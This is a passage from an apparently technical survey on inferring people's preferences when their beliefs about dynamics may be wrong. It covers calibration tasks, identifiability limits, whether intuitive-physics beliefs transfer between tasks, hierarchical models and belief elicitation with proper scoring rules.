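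Simulations by Reddy and colleagues worked with fewer than 64 tasks, possibly because the simulated users were certain where each button would take them. Any of the 49 cells in the grid could be the target, and the researchers varied the number of calibration tasks from 1 to 49, with 1,000 demonstrations of each. They inferred the belief as a full table of probabilities, which has 9,408 unknowns, and even 49 tasks supply only 7,203 equations.

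One simulated user mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere, like the user in the comparison with SERD. Another user's mix-up depended on location, so they might expect "left" to move them down in the top half of the grid and right in the bottom half. The researchers scored how well the inferred belief predicted the next cell the user expected. Accuracy rose with the number of tasks and was much higher when the mix-up was the same everywhere.

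The counting does not predict that last difference, because the table has separate entries for every cell, so the algorithm cannot apply what it learns about one cell to another, and both users think they can reach the same neighbours from each cell. The difference may come from which cells the users visited. A confused user's actual moves follow the real grid's dynamics, so a user whose confusion changes halfway up the grid may get stuck at the border and leave other cells unvisited.

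Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the belief to next cells that some action can reach. The table then needs at most three free numbers for each cell and action, or 588 in all, and the task count falls from 64 to 4. In the simulations, this restriction sometimes helped when the mix-up was the same everywhere, but its effect varied when the mix-up depended on location.

### Choosing goals that reveal a belief

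An observer who can choose the tasks can pick ones where behaviour reveals more. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the policy of an agent that succeeds at enough known goals determines the environment's dynamics. The method amounts to offering bets. At the fork, the observer could ask someone to take Left a hundred times, and let them win either by reaching A at most k times or by reaching it more than k times. The person's first move shows which they are trying for. As k increases, someone with q = 0.8 switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k is near 80, so the switching point reveals q.

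If a goal has up to n steps to complete in order, and the agent's chance of success is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible chance, the error in the estimate of a probability P is at most

√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))).

For P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0, this bound is about 0.06. When the next step settles every goal, an agent that always takes the best action shows only which action it ranks higher, and Richens and colleagues prove that this gives no useful bound on any single probability. One-step tasks do reveal q at the fork, but only because the person chooses soft-optimally, so the observer can infer how strong a preference is from how often the person acts on it.

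The theorem is mainly about real dynamics and competent AI agents. Richens and colleagues note that the same procedure recovers an agent's subjective model if the agent is nearly optimal under that model. Their proof assumes the agent never chooses at random, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original result to agents that do, as long as δ is below one half.

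With people, the bets are the difficulty, because someone may have a clear idea of where Left leads and still misjudge how many of a hundred tries will succeed. The observer would then mistake poor arithmetic for a false belief about where Left leads.

### When every reward is unknown

Sharing a belief is much less useful without a known reward. Suppose an observer watches someone at the fork on many different days, when the person has different reasons to prefer A or B. The belief q stays the same, while the preference Δ_i changes. On day i the log-odds of Left are (2q − 1)Δ_i. If these come out as 1.2, 0.6 and −1.8 on three days, all of these people fit:

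| Belief q | Preference for A on the three days |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2, 1, −3 |
| 0.65 | 4, 2, −6 |
| 0.2 | −2, −1, 3 |

The ratios are the same in every row, so the observer learns that the second day's preference was half as strong as the first day's. They learn only a minimum size for each preference, because 2q − 1 cannot exceed 1, and they never learn which place the person preferred. Each further day adds one equation and one unknown, so the observer is always one equation short. A single day with a known prize would supply the missing equation.

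The grid has the same problem, even with far more than 96 tasks. If rewards depend only on the cell and are otherwise unknown, the observer can choose any value function for each task and find a reward that produces it:

r_i(s) = V_i(s) − log Σ exp(γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V_i(s')),

where the outer sum runs over actions. Now replace the belief about each button with an even mixture of what the other three buttons do. All the differences between buttons change sign and shrink to a third of their size. Multiplying every value by −3 restores the original choices exactly. The observer therefore cannot rule out a person who has the buttons backwards and finds the best cells the worst.

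This is one case of a wider ambiguity. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) studies models that, like this one, turn products of two unknown functions into choice probabilities. Even sufficiently varied data determine the two functions only up to an invertible linear transformation. Here the functions are the believed differences between actions and the values of the cells. For the 7×7 grid, the transformation leaves 48 × 48 = 2,304 numbers free. Another 49 × 48 = 2,352 are undetermined because the unknown reward can absorb whatever the four buttons are believed to have in common in each cell. So for a belief that gives every outcome a nonzero probability, roughly half of the 9,408 numbers stay unknown however many tasks the observer adds.

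This helps to explain why inverse soft Q-learning usually fails without known rewards.

### One reward with a changing horizon

Economists can get different projections without changing the person's goals. An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, consider someone whose decisions end at a fixed date. The future values change as that date approaches, even if the reward and the belief do not. Subtracting one year's log-odds from the next year's cancels the reward and leaves the belief weighted by the change in values. The observer cannot choose the values freely for each year, as they could for each task in the grid, because one reward produces the values in all the years.

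With J states, the method needs choices from 2J consecutive periods, or 98 for the 7×7 grid. The observer must also already know what the person believes about one action in one state. An and colleagues defend this assumption by citing a survey in which people's beliefs about their own survival matched the actuarial figures at age 68. If the observer knows the person's beliefs about one action in every state, J + 1 periods are enough. In either case, the choices must change enough over time, and the observer still needs the usual known discount factor and anchored reward.

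An and colleagues applied the method to American women's decisions about whether to work, with household income divided into low, medium and high. They estimated that households were too optimistic about a low income rising and too pessimistic about a high income falling. With correct beliefs, women with low and medium incomes would work more and women with high incomes would work less.

These estimates are valid only if the households do not learn. That is a strong assumption about people who see their own income every year, and it becomes less plausible the more periods the method needs.

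Models of competing firms also require some beliefs to be known in advance. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), researchers can recover both a firm's payoffs and its beliefs if they know its beliefs at two points and some variable meets an exclusion restriction, meaning it has no direct effect on part of the model. In one application, researchers found that Burger King held biased beliefs, and that assuming its beliefs were unbiased made competition look less important than it was.

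### Learning a person's whole way of planning

Shah and colleagues assumed that a person's whole way of planning, not just their dynamics belief, stays the same in similar environments, so they modelled it with one neural network across tasks. They recognised that this does not rule out the sign-reversed explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann described, so they added one of two further assumptions. The first is that the observer knows the rewards in some tasks and can use those tasks for calibration. The second is that the person is close to optimal, so an observer who knows no rewards can first train the network on simulated people who plan perfectly.

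The simulated people moved around 14×14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were short-sighted. Others discounted the future inconsistently, and either foresaw their own temptations or did not. Overconfident people overestimated the probability of a move's most likely result, and underconfident people underestimated it. Shah and colleagues also included people with no bias, and gave every type a noisy version, making twelve types in all. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations. Methods that were given known rewards used 7,000 of these for calibration and had to infer the rewards in the other 1,000.

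The researchers then planned with each inferred reward and measured how much true reward the plan collected, as a share of the maximum possible. The rows for overconfidence and underconfidence are most relevant here because those errors are false beliefs about dynamics.

| Simulated person | Assume perfect planning | Assume soft-optimal choice | Learn planning, some rewards known | Learn planning, no rewards known |
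|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Underconfident | 88.0% | 74.7% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| Underconfident, noisy | 86.7% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 92.4% |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

On average, learning how people plan beats both fixed assumptions, but it helps little with false beliefs. In all four false-belief rows, the version with known rewards does worse than the better fixed assumption, and the version without known rewards gains at most 2.2 percentage points. The high average comes largely from noisy people who discount inconsistently. Learning still spares the observer from having to know in advance which fixed assumption to make, and the wrong one can be disastrous, as in the 7.0% result.

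The task may also hide errors in the inferred belief. An observer who finds the most rewarding square can collect nearly all the available reward by going there and staying, even with a poor estimate of how the person expected to get there.

Shah and colleagues base their pessimism about neural networks on comparisons with an exact planning calculation. For people who chose without noise, the exact method did better in every case, reaching 98.1% for perfect planners against 86.9% for the network with known rewards. It often failed for people whose choices were noisy, and it averaged 71.9% over all twelve cases. The exact method's advantage therefore depends on assuming the right kind of noise.

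Without the initial training on perfect planners, the network that learned planning and rewards together correctly predicted 72.4% of a perfect planner's moves in new grids, compared with 63.6% with the training. But acting on the rewards it inferred collected only 2.6% of the possible reward. The network had found a combination of planning and reward that predicted behaviour well even though the reward was wrong.

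Sharing only a noise level across tasks is simpler, but it represents a false belief poorly. A false belief may ruin one task and hardly matter in another, so no single noise level describes both. In simulations from *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, the fitted noise stayed about the same across reward functions for short-sighted simulated people, but varied more for those who were too optimistic about what their actions would do.

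### Larger models of many people and tasks

Binz and colleagues have since built Centaur, a much larger model of human behaviour, by further training a language model on data from psychology experiments. Pirolli (2025) reports in *Not Even Wrong* that the data cover about 60,000 people, 160 tasks and more than 10 million choices. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than models designed for particular tasks, and also worked on tasks it had not seen.

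Better predictions of this kind improve an observer's estimate of the policy, but they do not separate the person's beliefs from their rewards. Pirolli objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur predicts a person's next choice well when given their earlier ones, but often behaves unlike a person when it has to produce a whole sequence itself. In some runs it did not adapt at all after the rewarded option changed.

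Inverse reinforcement learning across many tasks keeps the reward separate, usually by assuming that everyone's beliefs are right. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) combine records from many people who want different things in the same environment. They describe each person's policy as a weighted mixture of a few shared patterns, which lets them fill in what someone would do in places they never visited. They then convert the patterns into rewards, using the transitions that really occurred.

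The first step would work equally well for people who shared a false belief, as long as their policies still fitted such a mixture, but the conversion would not, because it assumes that people expected what actually happened. Tran and colleagues want to predict, for example, how commuters will re-route when a train line closes. If the commuters all wrongly believed that the line was fast, the method would wrongly infer that they liked it for some other reason, and would use that false preference to predict their new routes.

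## Whether a dynamics belief carries over from one task to another

If a person's dynamics belief changes between calibration and the target task, the observer can misjudge the reward. We can calculate the exact size of this error at the fork.

Let q_c be the person's belief during calibration and q_t their belief in the target task. With a prize worth 1 at A, the log-odds of going Left are (2q_c − 1)/λ in calibration and (2q_t − 1)Δ/λ in the target task. An observer who thinks the belief has stayed the same divides the second by the first, as before. If the noise is equal in both tasks, the observer reports

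estimated Δ = Δ (2q_t − 1) / (2q_c − 1).

For a person with q_c = 0.8 who really prefers A by 2, the estimates are:

| Belief in the target task, q_t | Target log-odds of Left (λ = 1) | Estimated Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 0.65 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.67 |

A person who is a little less sure where the road leads in the target task seems to care half as much about A. A person who has come to think that Left leads to B more often than to A seems to prefer B. Unequal noise would only multiply the estimate by a positive number, so it could change the size of the estimated preference but not its direction. A change of belief can change both, and it cannot be detected from the target record alone.

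The relative error is 2(q_t − q_c)/(2q_c − 1), so the same change causes a larger relative error when the person was unsure during calibration. If q_c is 0.8, a rise of 0.05 raises the estimate by 17%. If q_c is 0.55, the same rise doubles the estimate.

More data makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose q_t = 0.4 and the observer records 100 choices in each task. The estimate is near −0.67, with a 95% interval from roughly −1.5 to 0.1, so a careful observer would still be unsure of the sign. With 10,000 choices in each task, the interval shrinks to about −0.75 to −0.59, and the observer becomes sure that the person prefers B, even though the person prefers A by 2.

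Larger tasks behave in the same way. Write T_c and T_t for the two beliefs and V for the person's value function in the target task. One reward that fits the target choices perfectly under the wrong belief T_c is

r(s,a) + γ Σ [T_t(s'|s,a) − T_c(s'|s,a)] V(s'),

and the others differ from it by potential shaping. The added term is zero wherever the belief has not changed. It is also zero where the person thinks every possible next state is equally good, so some changes of belief do no harm at all. The harm comes from actions whose expected outcomes have changed and matter a great deal to the person.

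### The same tube with water and with a ball

Psychologists have mostly used physics problems to study how far people's beliefs carry over from one task to another. These problems have known answers, and two of them can look different but share the same physics. In *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986) laid a clear plastic tube, coiled into a spiral, flat on a table and asked 80 students to draw the path of a ball rolling out of its open end and the path of water pumped through the same tube. Both come out in a straight line, but many people expect the ball to keep curving. Fifty-three students drew the water's path correctly, but only 31 drew the ball's correctly. An observer who used the water problem for calibration would credit many students with a correct belief that they did not apply to the ball.

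Half the students did the water problem first, which allowed a test of transfer. Among students who got the water right, 58% of those who did the water problem first also got the ball right, against 37% of those who did the ball problem first. Kaiser and colleagues found no significant difference and concluded that solving the water problem had not helped. That conclusion is a little strong, because with only 26 and 27 students in the two groups, the figures are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of more than 40 percentage points. But transfer was far from complete, since 11 of the 26 students who had just drawn the water correctly then drew the ball wrongly, with the same tube in front of them.

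A further experiment, with 81 women, added a rifle with a curved barrel as another familiar problem. Nobody had fired one, but many people in a pilot study said they had seen them in cartoons. The results showed no sign of transfer. Of the women who solved both familiar problems, 11 of 21 got the ball problem right when it came last, and 17 of 30 when it came first.

Their explanations are useful to anyone designing a calibration task. Some said that the rifle barrel curved less than the tube, or that water would not pick up a curving "momentum" as a ball would. Others thought that the bullet's speed kept it straight. One student, who had earned As in two years of high-school physics, said that bullets always go straight and that water seems to as well, but imagined the ball following the tube around. These details are irrelevant to the physics, but each led someone to treat the problems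 as different.

Kaiser and colleagues suggest that people first look for a relevant memory and use a general theory of motion only when they find none. If so, an observer who calibrates on a familiar task measures what the person remembers, but on an unfamiliar target task the person would use their theory, which the observer has not measured. However, these students drew paths without having to act on them, and people's drawings can be less accurate than their actions, as *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* reports for a pendulum.

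### Knowledge in pieces

Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn science, has a more radical explanation, called "knowledge in pieces". On this view, an untrained person has no theory of motion, only hundreds or thousands of small explanatory ideas, and the details of a situation determine which ones come to mind. Opponents of this view think untrained people have something like a theory, which is wrong but fairly consistent. One example is the impetus theory, in which a moving object carries an internal force that gradually runs out.

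diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, tested a striking result from the consistency camp. Ioannides and Vosniadou had asked 105 Greek children, from kindergarten to high school, 27 questions about forces, and almost 90% of them seemed to use a single meaning of "force" throughout. When diSessa and colleagues put similar questions to 30 American children and teenagers, only 5 fitted any of the proposed meanings on all ten sets of questions. All 5 fell into the loosest category, for which mentioning gravity every time was practically enough. Even with two misses in ten allowed, only 10 of the 21 who were past preschool fitted any meaning.

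The scoring was more lenient than the original, which should have made consistency easier to find. But the interviewers alternated between asking about "a force" and "a push or pull", and diSessa and colleagues concede that this might have made the answers less consistent. There is still no agreed figure from later studies. Clark, Menekse and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence*, report that consistency varies substantially across an international series of studies.

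A win for the consistency camp in this dispute wouldn't be enough for an observer, because that camp's idea of consistency is weaker than the one calibration needs. The largest group in the Greek study, 24 of the 105 children, judged the force on a stationary object by its size and the force on a moving object by its motion. Ioannides and Vosniadou reasonably count these children as consistent, since they always switched rules at the same point. But an observer who calibrated on stationary objects and then watched the children deal with moving ones would be using the wrong belief.

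People may answer two problems differently even when they notice that the problems are alike. diSessa and colleagues describe an experiment by Michael Ranney, who asked people to predict the paths of a pendulum bob released in mid-swing and a trapeze artist letting go in mid-swing. Only 20% gave matching predictions. Among predictions from people who called the two situations "fundamentally similar", 31% matched. Some of the mismatch may be unreliability, since someone asked twice about the same pendulum might also draw two different paths. Asking the same question twice would give a baseline for interpreting such figures.

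Outside physics, there is less evidence, and it is mixed. diSessa and colleagues cite a study of evolutionary biology, modelled on Vosniadou's methods, in which roughly 80% of people applied one explanatory framework consistently. They also cite O'Malley and Draper, who think that computer users have fragmented ideas of how a system works because people who can try things on the machine don't need a complete model. This is plausible, but diSessa and colleagues note that it lacked focused empirical support. The evidence is too limited to assume that causal beliefs in general are as inconsistent as beliefs about balls in tubes, or as consistent as the biology study suggests.

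### One mental simulator or several

Many cognitive scientists now favour a very different view, in which the mind uses one physics simulator for every scene. Ullman et al. (2017) compare it to the physics engine of a video game, a program that moves objects forward step by step under approximate physical rules. On this view, people's errors come largely from the simulator's inputs, such as a blurred impression of an object's speed. Some brain evidence fits this. *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain* reports that activity in the same network of regions indicated an object's mass whether people saw it splash, fall or get blown along. The pattern appeared in 31 of 32 participants. This shows that people represent mass in a form they could reuse in other scenes, but not that they apply the same rules of motion everywhere.

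If this picture is right, calibration is safer, but the dynamics belief may still change between tasks, because the same engine will give vaguer probabilities when the person can see less. At the fork, poor visibility might move q from 0.8 to 0.65 and halve the estimated preference. Blur with no preferred direction would push q towards 0.5 but not past it, so the observer would still get the sign of the preference right. With knowledge in pieces, the observer could get even the sign wrong, because the person may apply a different idea in the new task, and that idea may predict the opposite outcome.

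Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021) argue in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* that one general engine cannot explain the errors people make. People judge fairly well whether a tower of blocks will fall, and researchers have explained this with a simulator that applies the physics of solid objects. But people make basic, systematic errors about balance beams, which obey the same physics. The random procedure that generated the towers for one well-known experiment would occasionally produce a balance beam, so an engine good enough for the towers should also handle the beams. Davis and colleagues report that blurred perception does not account for people's errors with beams.

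They also retell a story from the psychologist Rebecca Lawson, an experienced scuba diver. Lawson swam out to a boat to fetch weight belts for three people, put on one, took another in each hand, slipped overboard and sank straight to the bottom of the harbour. Lawson knew what weight belts do. An observer who had watched Lawson carry them on land for years might have concluded from this dive that Lawson wanted to sink.

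Several recent studies take the middle position that people have more than one way of predicting what will happen and switch between them. Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023) point out that people must then somehow decide which one to use, and that the known rules of thumb, such as "people simulate more when the picture is realistic", do not always hold. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) models when people switch from simulation to shortcuts. Paulun et al. (2025) studied how people judge an object's elasticity, or bounciness. They identified 23 features of the motion that vary with elasticity across 100,000 simulated bounces. A weighted combination of these features predicts elasticity reliably, but people seem to use one feature at a time and switch flexibly between features instead of combining them.

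If people switch like this, their belief may change even within the target task. Suppose our person with Δ = 2 uses q = 0.8 on half of the days and q = 0.4 on the other half. They go Left 77% of the time on the q = 0.8 days and 40% on the others, or 58% overall. An observer who assumes q = 0.8 throughout estimates a preference of about 0.6, less than a third of the true value of 2.

*Probing flexible adaptation of internal physics models in humans* (Aldegheri and Fleming, 2025) describes a task that directly tests whether people have one general model of physics or several specialised ones. People use a small on-screen pusher to move a box, a rope, a piece of cloth or a heap of grains to a goal. This design is more useful than most in the field for studying choices, because people act instead of drawing or answering questions, and the experimenter sets the goal. The controls are the same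 for all four materials, so the task could show whether a belief fitted to what people do with boxes also predicts what they do with cloth.

### Carrying a judged mass into a sliding task

Beliefs sometimes carry over. Neupärtl, Tatai and Rothkopf (2020), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about objects’ masses transfers to a visuomotor decision task*, had people slide a simulated puck towards a target. The longer a person held down a button, the faster the puck set off. For the puck to stop on the target, the press had to last for a time proportional to m√x, where m is the puck's mass and x the distance to the target. Twenty students took part, and the researchers excluded four from the analysis.

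The students first took 50 shots in which the screen went black as soon as they released the button, so they never saw where the puck went. They then took 200 shots with two pucks of different colours and masses, and watched them slide. Next came 100 shots with a new puck, again with a black screen. Finally, they watched a film of 24 collisions between the new puck and the two familiar ones, then took another 100 blind shots with the new puck, which they never saw slide.

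Before the students watched the film of collisions, the new puck stopped on average 2.87 metres from the target in the simulated world, where shots started between one and five metres away. After the film, the average error was 1.63 metres, compared with 0.93 metres earlier for the pucks they could watch. The students had evidently learned something about mass from the collisions and used it to decide how long to press. Neupärtl and colleagues take this as evidence that people use the same physical quantity to interpret both situations.

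The result is good evidence for a limited kind of transfer. The new puck was always the heaviest or the lightest of the three, so students would also have improved if they had noticed only which way it differed and pressed longer or shorter to match. They carried over a fact about one object. They had learned how pucks slide in the sliding task, with feedback, and they kept using the same button on the same screen. In the first 50 shots, their presses fitted a simple proportional rule slightly better than the correct square-root rule (a Bayes factor of 1.88, which is weak evidence). With feedback, the square-root rule fitted clearly better (a Bayes factor of 9.71). An observer who had used the first 50 shots for calibration would have recorded a belief that the students soon gave up.

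### Calibration tasks that resemble the target

The obvious fix is to make the calibration task as similar as possible to the target task from the person's point of view. A physicist treats water and a ball leaving the same tube as the same problem, but many of Kaiser's students did not, and some of the preschoolers diSessa and colleagues interviewed thought a block's colour affected the forces on it. It is therefore safer to keep the controls, display, materials, time pressure and the rest of the setting the same, and to change only where the prize is, as Reddy and colleagues did with the flags in Lunar Lander.

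The better a calibration task matches one target task, the less researchers can infer from it about other tasks. A navigation company could use a calibration task at one junction to learn what drivers believe about that junction. To learn their beliefs across a whole city, it would have to sample many kinds of junction and measure how much the beliefs vary between them.

### A common belief with task deviations

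A hierarchical model makes that variation part of the estimate. It assumes that a person has a common belief and departs from it somewhat in each task. At the fork, write b for 2q − 1, which runs from −1 (Left surely leads to B) to 1 (Left surely leads to A). For task t the model is

b_t = μ + ε_t,

where μ is the common belief and the deviations ε_t have mean zero and standard deviation τ.

Suppose the observer leaves a prize worth 1 at each of five forks, with λ = 1, and after many choices finds b equal to 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The estimates of μ and τ are then 0.6 and about 0.16. At a sixth fork, where the reward is unknown, the best guess for b is 0.6, with a two-standard-deviation range of about 0.25 to 0.95. If the target log-odds are 1.2, the person's preference for A is probably between 1.3 and 4.7. An observer who assumed a single shared belief of 0.6 would report exactly 2.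 If the five values were twice as spread out, the range for b would include negative numbers, and the observer could not be confident even that the person prefers A.

Recording more choices at the five forks would not narrow this range, because it comes from differences between forks. Calibrating on more forks would help only a little. If the spread between forks stayed the same, even an unlimited number of forks would leave a range of about 1.3 to 4.2.

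With several calibration tasks, the model can estimate the common belief μ and how much the person's beliefs typically vary between tasks (τ). With only one, it cannot estimate τ. Even with several, it cannot estimate the deviation ε in the target task, because the target log-odds are (μ + ε)Δ and the observer knows neither ε nor Δ. This is the original degeneracy on a smaller scale. The model therefore assumes that ε comes from the same distribution as the deviations in the calibration tasks. If those tasks are all games and the target is a real commute, that assumption may be badly wrong without any sign of it in the data. The estimate of τ will also absorb anything else that varies between tasks, such as choice noise or how much the person wants the prize.

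The usual bell-shaped distribution of deviations is a poor choice if people switch between a few distinct ideas. Someone who has b = 0.8 at half of the forks and b = −0.8 at the rest averages b = 0, which they don't believe at any fork. A model with two clusters would describe this person better, but the observer would still have to work out which cluster the target belongs to.

Neupärtl and colleagues fitted a model of this general type, with a separate mass belief for each person and puck. They estimated each person's timing noise from the shots with feedback, then held it fixed so that a changed belief could not later be mistaken for a change in noise. They also used those shots to compare three assumptions about how much people mind missing, and found that a penalty growing with the square of the miss fitted best. Under that assumption, people who had shot pucks of 1.5 and 2.0 kilograms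 acted as though the pucks weighed 1.52 and 1.88 kilograms. Neupärtl and colleagues treat this closeness to the real masses as evidence for the squared penalty. That is reasonable after people have seen the results of 100 shots with each puck, but it would be circular in a task where their beliefs about mass might be wrong.

They could estimate a new belief for the new puck only because they knew that everyone was aiming at the bullseye. Without that knowledge, a press 20% longer than usual could mean that the person thinks the puck is 20% heavier or wants it to go 44% farther.

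### A held-out task with a known reward

An observer can also test whether a belief carries over before relying on it. They set aside one task with a known reward, fit the belief to the remaining calibration tasks, and check whether the fitted belief predicts the person's choices in the held-out task. If it does not, something has changed between the tasks.

The held-out task should differ from the calibration tasks in the same ways the target task does. In Lunar Lander, fitting the belief to play at eight landing sites and predicting play at a ninth would be a weak test, because the craft and the controls are the same at all nine. Telling players to hover, with a known reward for hovering, would be a stronger test.

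At the fork, suppose calibration gives q = 0.8 and the observer then puts a prize worth 1 at A in the target setting. If the belief carries over, the person will go Left 65% of the time. If their belief in the target setting is 0.4, they will go Left only 45% of the time, and about 50 choices give the observer an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional 5% test. If their belief is 0.65, they will go Left 57% of the time, and the observer needs about 360 choices for the same chance of detection. Assuming 0.8 when the belief is 0.65 halves the estimated preference, so a short test can easily miss an error that matters. A prize worth three times as much would reduce the number of choices needed to about 50, provided the person values it three times as much.

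A failed test does not show whether the person holds a different belief, chooses more carelessly or cares less about the prize. More carelessness or less interest in the prize would bring the choices closer to an even split, but neither would make the person go Right more often than Left. If the person does go Right more often, the likely causes are a reversed belief or a preference for right turns, and moving the prize to B would tell them apart.

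Passing the test is not conclusive either, because the held-out task offers a prize and the target task does not. A driver may think harder about the route when there is a prize than on an ordinary morning, and the observer wants to know what the driver believes on ordinary mornings.

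## Asking people what they expect to happen

An observer can ask a driver what they expect to happen on the bridge, which researchers call elicitation. The observer then uses the driver's answers in place of the real dynamics to infer the reward from the driver's choices. This method doesn't require a task with a known reward. The driver can also answer on an ordinary morning about the road in question, so the observer doesn't have to assume that a belief from another task carries over.

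If someone at the fork goes Left with log-odds of 1.2 and says that Left leads to A with probability 0.8, then Δ = 2, provided the answer accurately reports their belief. In a larger task, the observer uses the reported belief as T in the earlier formula for the reward. The observer still has to anchor or restrict the reward, because knowing the belief doesn't remove the ambiguity from potential shaping.

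### Actions the person would not take

A choice depends on what the person expects from every available action, including the ones they reject. In the fork example so far, Right was always the reverse of Left, so the belief about one road determined the belief about the other. If we drop that assumption, and q_L and q_R are the believed chances of reaching A by going Left and by going Right, the log-odds of Left are (q_L − q_R)Δ. Suppose the person reports q_L = 0.8 and the log-odds are 1.2. Then Δ is 2 if q_R is 0.2, 6 if q_R is 0.6, and −12 if q_R is 0.9. Because the sign of Δ can change with q_R, an observer who asks only about the road the person takes can't tell which place they prefer.

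Questions about rejected actions are hard to word. Manski describes a survey with Jeff Dominitz that asked high-school students in Madison, Wisconsin, what they would earn at 30 and 40, first with only a high-school diploma and then with a college degree. The wording deliberately gave no reason for either outcome. A student told "suppose you decide against college" might imagine having failed an exam or found a good job, and would then predict earnings under those changed circumstances. The student's actual decision depends on what they would earn with and without college if their circumstances were otherwise the same. Manski is not certain that the students understood the distinction.

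The driver could make the same mistake. If asked about a morning when they chose the bridge, they might assume they had heard it was clear. It would be safer to ask how long they expect the crossing to take if a detour forces them over the bridge tomorrow at eight.

Vaguely described actions cause a related problem. van der Klaauw gives the example of asking someone how likely pregnancy is with a particular contraceptive. The answer depends partly on how carefully the person intends to use it, and so on how much they want to avoid pregnancy. It therefore mixes their preferences with the belief the observer wanted to measure.

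### Formats and what they reveal

Kaiser's students drew the path of a ball. A drawn path shows the next position the person expects at each point along it. If the person thinks each action has exactly one result, that is all the observer needs at those points. The drawing doesn't show what the person expects at positions off the path, or how sure they are. If the person would be steering, the drawing also depends on both their plan and their dynamics belief, so the observer should specify the actions, for example by saying, "Suppose you hold the tiller here for ten seconds."

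A marked landing point is quicker to collect but harder to interpret, because someone who marks where a puck will stop may be giving the most likely place, the average or the median. Koşar and O'Dea (2022), in *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models*, show that economists have had to decide case by case which of these an answer represents. Researchers in one study treated migrants' answers about how long they wanted to live in Germany as medians, while those in another treated the Social Security payments people expected as averages.

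Even a coarse answer can be useful, though. Anyone with q above 0.5 will say "A" when asked where Left leads. With log-odds of 1.2, the observer can then infer that the person prefers A by at least 1.2. Watching the same person on many days with unknown rewards never revealed which place they preferred.

A stated probability gives one number in T. For a quantity such as distance or income, the observer can build a distribution from several such answers. Dominitz and Manski first asked students for their median expected earnings, then for the chance of earning more than various amounts around it. *Relaxing the Rational Expectations Assumption* (Gong, 2020) uses a survey in which students at Berea College in Kentucky gave the three quartiles of their expected earnings. If a student's beliefs follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation is the distance between the first and third quartiles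 divided by 1.35.

People can use tokens to show a distribution without naming any probabilities. Suppose the observer divides the puck's track into one-metre bins and gives a person 20 tokens. If the person puts 5 tokens on the third metre, 12 on the fourth and 3 on the fifth, they have reported probabilities of 0.25, 0.6 and 0.15. The probabilities automatically sum to 1, and they can show two peaks, which a median would hide. But a person can't express a 2% chance with 20 tokens, and the choice of bins may suggest an answer.

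### Paying people for accurate reports

People may answer carelessly when nothing depends on the answer. A proper scoring rule is a payment scheme that gives people the highest average payment when they report what they really believe. The simplest one pays less as the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome grows, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. This works for people who care only about their average winnings, but cautious people may shade their reports towards 50% to make the payment more certain. *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, by Hossain and Okui, addresses this problem by making the report change the chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the amount paid, so attitudes to risk should no longer matter.

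At the fork, let z be the reported chance that Left leads to A. After the person goes Left, they win the prize with probability 1 − (1 − z)² if they arrive at A and 1 − z² if they arrive at B. Someone whose true belief is q expects to win with probability

1 − q(1 − z)² − (1 − q)z²,

which is highest at z = q. Any other report lowers it by (q − z)². The table gives the chances for a person who believes 0.8, with the preference an observer would infer from each report if the log-odds of Left are 1.2.

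| Reported z | Chance of prize if at A | Chance of prize if at B | Overall chance if q = 0.8 | Inferred Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% | 2 |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% | 3 |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% | none fits |

A person who believes the probability is 0.8 but reports 0.6 lowers their chance of winning the prize by four percentage points, an average loss of 32 cents if the prize is $8. This small misreport triples the observer's estimate of Δ, from 2 to 6, because the estimate divides by 2z − 1, which shrinks to zero as the report z approaches 0.5.

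Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether this payment rule makes people report truthfully. They told students the chance that a computer would select a red urn over a blue one and then asked them for that chance, so anyone who understood the question could answer correctly by repeating the number. All the students were told that accurate reports would maximise their chance of winning. One group of about 60 also saw how each possible report would change their chance of winning for each urn, and a second group of 60 did not.

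Students who saw the details gave a wrong number 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who did not. When the true chance was not 50%, the error rates were 52.8% and 20.3%, and the students who saw the details erred mostly towards 50%. Some of them explained afterwards that answering 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced errors, but not to the level of the group without the details. Another group learned the payoffs gradually from feedback, and their error rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

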